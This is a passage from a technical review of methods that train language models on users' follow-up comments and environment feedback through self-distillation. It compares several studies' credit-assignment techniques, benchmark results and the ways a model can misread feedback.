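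They also show that, in an idealised model, the advantage of a whole response equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. They assume that the model treats the message as Bayesian evidence about the response, which fits complaints poorly. A user is more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after the long answer than after a plain "YES", so strict Bayesian reasoning would make the long answer more probable, and the comma could earn a reward. The method penalises the comma because the prompt presents the message as guidance for a better answer.

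### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat data selected for signs of user feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 responses with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the four models learned from comments on text they had not written. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the last two columns show scores on parts of a newer version of Arena-Hard.

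| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the gains are small. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains don't come from imitation. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard prompts.

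Many follow-up messages are not feedback, so it matters how the method treats them. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 examples in which the next message was relevant to the response and others in which it was not. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. This is reassuring, but the examples are only illustrations. A stronger test would train on the same responses, each paired with a message from another conversation. If the scores still rose, the gains would not depend on what users had written.

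A relevant message can also be misleading feedback. In another example, the user asked the chatbot to rewrite an email "in a formal, professional tone", and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large penalties. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect training to make the model more formal when users need help with work emails, but the user may not have meant the request as a complaint.

The method lets a model adapt to one person. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. However, the model simulating the user was instructed to comment only on those preferences, so its messages were far easier to interpret than most real ones.

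### When the model misreads a comment

A thumbs-down leaves the referent open. In self-distillation, the policy's own reading of the comment settles it, and a misreading becomes a training error.

Suppose the user writes "That was wrong about the Moon" under the tides answer, which mentions the Moon in three sentences. If the policy applies the complaint to the third sentence, the correct explanation of why high water comes later each day becomes less probable, and the incorrect half-moon sentence may escape any penalty. Random misreadings will average out over many conversations, but a misreading that the policy makes every time will not. A policy that treats the half-moon claim as true is especially likely to attribute the error to another sentence.

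This may be why Qwen3-4B got worse on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably, but a fall of 1.2 points is weak evidence for this, especially since the same model gained the most on AlpacaEval.

Users' mistakes can also affect training. If someone wrongly insists that the largest tides come at half moon and the policy defers to them, training will penalise a true answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

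Text2Grad makes the reward model's interpretation of a critique explicit as a list of phrases, which a developer can compare with the critique. Self-distillation produces only a number for each token. A developer can plot these numbers to see which words lost probability, but has to guess why.

### Feedback that follows the response's own steps

The wording of feedback affects which tokens are penalized, even when its content is correct. Kara and Ersoy tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 difficult math problems. One version learned by self-distillation from a reference solution to each problem. Another learned from a critique by a much larger model, QwQ-32B, which followed the small model's solution step by step. A third used GRPO with a binary reward for the final answer. Each version attempted 30 test problems 12 times.

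| Training signal | Correct answers (%) | Correct by majority vote (%) | Correct at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Reference solution | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |

A reference solution is complete and correct, but it may use a different method from the model's. In the ferry problem, the model first works out that there are 240 passengers and then that 60 of them are children. A reference solution might instead calculate an average fare of £4.25 and multiply it by 240. Given this solution, the model assigns more probability to a second step about the average fare. The words "A quarter of them, or 60, are children" become less probable and receive a penalty, although they are true. The wrong figure of 200 adults also receives a penalty, as does much of the text around it.

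Kara and Ersoy found this pattern in their plots. Even a fully correct attempt had negative advantages almost throughout with a reference solution, but positive ones with the step-by-step critique. When an attempt contained an error, the advantages under the critique dropped sharply at the faulty step and were positive for the earlier steps. This is similar to what human step labels provide, but it doesn't require a separate reward model.

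The critique worked because it copied the correct steps. The larger model had instructions to repeat them as closely as possible, replace the first wrong step with a correct one, and continue in the same notation. Two other ways of writing the feedback went wrong:

- When the critique quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the tokens of the wrong step became more probable, so training would have rewarded them.
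- When the critique only stated that a step was correct, without repeating it, the tokens of that step became less probable.

Kara and Ersoy suspect that induction heads are responsible. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same words will follow again. Quoting an error gives them the error to copy. The plots fit this hypothesis but don't test it.

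If the effect carries over to ordinary comments, it is a serious problem, because people naturally quote what they object to. A user who writes "'The largest tides come at half moon' is wrong" could make that sentence more probable in the second pass, and one who writes "The part about gravity was right" could make the gravity sentence less probable. The evidence so far is a few plots from one small model, and a larger model may respond more to the comment's meaning.

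The accuracy figures are also rough. Over 360 attempts, the step-by-step critique produced 129 correct answers and the reference solution 110. Two problems, with 12 attempts each, could account for the whole difference. Kara and Ersoy also saved several versions of each model during training and chose the best one separately for each measure, using the same 30 problems on which they reported results. This makes all the figures too high and could have affected the comparison.

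Kara and Ersoy deliberately tested the binary reward on problems that the model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, because earlier work suggested that self-distillation has the greatest advantage there. Such problems put the binary reward at a disadvantage because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

Producing the critique also required a model almost 20 times the size of the one in training, with access to the reference solution. When an attempt was poor from the start, the larger model had little to copy and wrote a new solution, so the penalties became diffuse again.

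### Credit for phrases that suit any prompt

Even when the model understands the feedback, the log ratio can reward text that had little to do with success. Shen and colleagues show that, if the model's two sets of predictions are consistent with a single probability distribution $P$, the advantages of a response add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = \log\frac{P(z\mid x,y)}{P(z\mid x)},$$

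where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the response and $z$ the feedback. The right-hand side measures how much more predictable the response makes the feedback. A response can do this by solving the problem well, but also by using phrases that tend to accompany good answers to any problem. This is much like the hedging example, except that the model now supplies the misleading association itself.

Their example is a programming problem about binary strings. The word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To find such generic credit, Shen and colleagues replace the problem with an unrelated one, $x'$, but keep the response and the feedback. Words that remain probable are not specific to the problem. Their method, CREDIT, uses this in a corrected reward,

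$$R_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - \lambda\log\pi(y_t\mid x',z,y_{<t}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. In practice, a slowly updated copy of the policy makes the predictions that use the feedback.

Suppose the feedback raises the probability of a filler word from 0.6 to 0.9 and the probability of the right algorithm's name from 0.3 to 0.5. The original rewards are similar, at 0.41 and 0.51. With the unrelated problem, the filler word has a probability of 0.8 and the algorithm's name has a probability of 0.01. The corrected rewards are 0.43 and 0.97, so the reward for the name is now more than twice the reward for the filler word.

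Shen and colleagues tested CREDIT on science questions and tool use. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.4 | 54.6 |
| Self-distillation | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CREDIT | 67.0 | 68.2 |

The generic credit is a flaw, but the uncorrected signal was still much better than GRPO's single reward. More than half of OLMo's gain from the correction came from biology questions, where its score rose from 42.0 to 54.1. Each of those scores has a margin of error of more than 11 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On programming problems, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1 to 49.8, and stronger corrections made the results worse.

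The feedback in these experiments consisted of test results and reference answers. For user comments, credit that doesn't depend on the prompt may be right. If someone complains about flattery, "Great question!" is at fault whatever the question was. A correction designed to remove shortcuts could also remove part of what the user asked for.

### Learning to predict the feedback

Self-distillation can only teach a policy what the feedback helps it to do. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that feedback often helped agents very little. Their agents handled customer-service requests in τ-bench Retail and did tasks across simulated apps in AppWorld. The feedback was whatever the environment returned after an action, such as a tool's output, with no label for success or failure.

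With ordinary self-distillation, Qwen3-4B solved 29.4 per cent of the customer-service tasks at least once in four attempts. The version that could see the feedback solved only 30.1 per cent, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from that version.

They also trained the model to predict what the environment would return after each action. The teacher, which was the version that saw the feedback, now solved 46.7 per cent of the tasks, and the policy itself solved 38.7 per cent. GRPO, which used a reward for success, solved 33.3 per cent. Training can therefore improve the ability to use feedback, but a better teacher did not always produce a better policy. With less weight on prediction, the teacher reached 49.1 per cent, but the policy reached only 36.5 per cent.

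More information could also make ordinary self-distillation worse. In the main comparison, adding the correct solution details and success and failure labels lowered its score from 30.4 to 22.5 per cent, below the untrained model's 27.2 per cent. Kara and Ersoy's diffuse penalties are one possible explanation for the drop, but Guo and colleagues did not test it.

Developers could apply the same idea to chat by training a model to predict users' follow-up messages. A model that can anticipate "I said YES or NO only" may be better at working out what the complaint is about. But users' messages are much harder to predict than tool outputs, which follow fairly regular rules.

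### Using the comment only to locate the credit

In self-distillation, the model's reading of the comment determines both which tokens get credit and whether that credit is positive or negative. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these decisions in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. They train models on several automatic rewards at once, such as whether a database query has the right format, runs without errors and returns the right result. Each reward determines the sign and size of its own credit, and the model's predictions determine only which tokens receive more of it.

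To locate a reward, the model processes its response once with the information behind every reward and once with one reward's information left out. For the reward on running without errors, that information is the database's error message. The relevance of token $t$ to reward $k$, written $q_{k,t}$, is the distance between the two sets of predictions at that position. The reward's advantage is then multiplied by

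$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance over the response and $\beta$ is 0.5. If a token is eight times as relevant as the average, an advantage of −1 becomes −4.5 there. A token with no relevance still receives −0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward's total over the response stays the same.

Leaving out one reward's information gives a cleaner comparison than adding a comment to a bare prompt, because extra text can change a model's predictions regardless of what the text contains.

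Zhai and colleagues also compare the assigned relevance with the part of the response that the reward is known to be about, a comparison that most credit-assignment studies lack. They used instructions such as ending with a particular phrase, which an automatic checker can verify by reading a known part of the response. In 192 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, the required ending made up 4.4 per cent of the tokens but received 39.6 per cent of the relevance. Across all the instructions that the responses followed, the relevant parts made up 10.1 per cent of the tokens and received 27.6 per cent of the relevance. The method clearly gives these parts a disproportionate share of the relevance, but most of it still falls outside them.

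Broken instructions were harder to locate. The relevant parts made up 9.5 per cent of the tokens and received 17.7 per cent of the relevance. When required text was missing, the relevance tended to fall where that text should have been, such as on the first token of a response that lacked an opening quotation mark. This handles omissions better than penalising other phrases, as Text2Grad may do.

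On database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 71.6 per cent when each reward applied evenly to the whole response and 73.2 per cent when the reward was weighted towards relevant tokens. The average fell to 71.0 per cent when Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response. Shuffling kept the same rewards and the same mixture of weights, so the gain came from placing the weights on the right tokens. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6 per cent. Replaying the responses made each training step 10 to 20 per cent longer.

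Zhai and colleagues used programs rather than people to judge the responses, but their method could also use a thumbs-down with a written comment. The thumbs-down would make the credit negative, and the comment would determine which part of the response receives most of the penalty. If the policy matched "That was wrong about the Moon" to the wrong sentence, that sentence could still receive the largest penalty, but the mistake could not turn the penalty into a reward.
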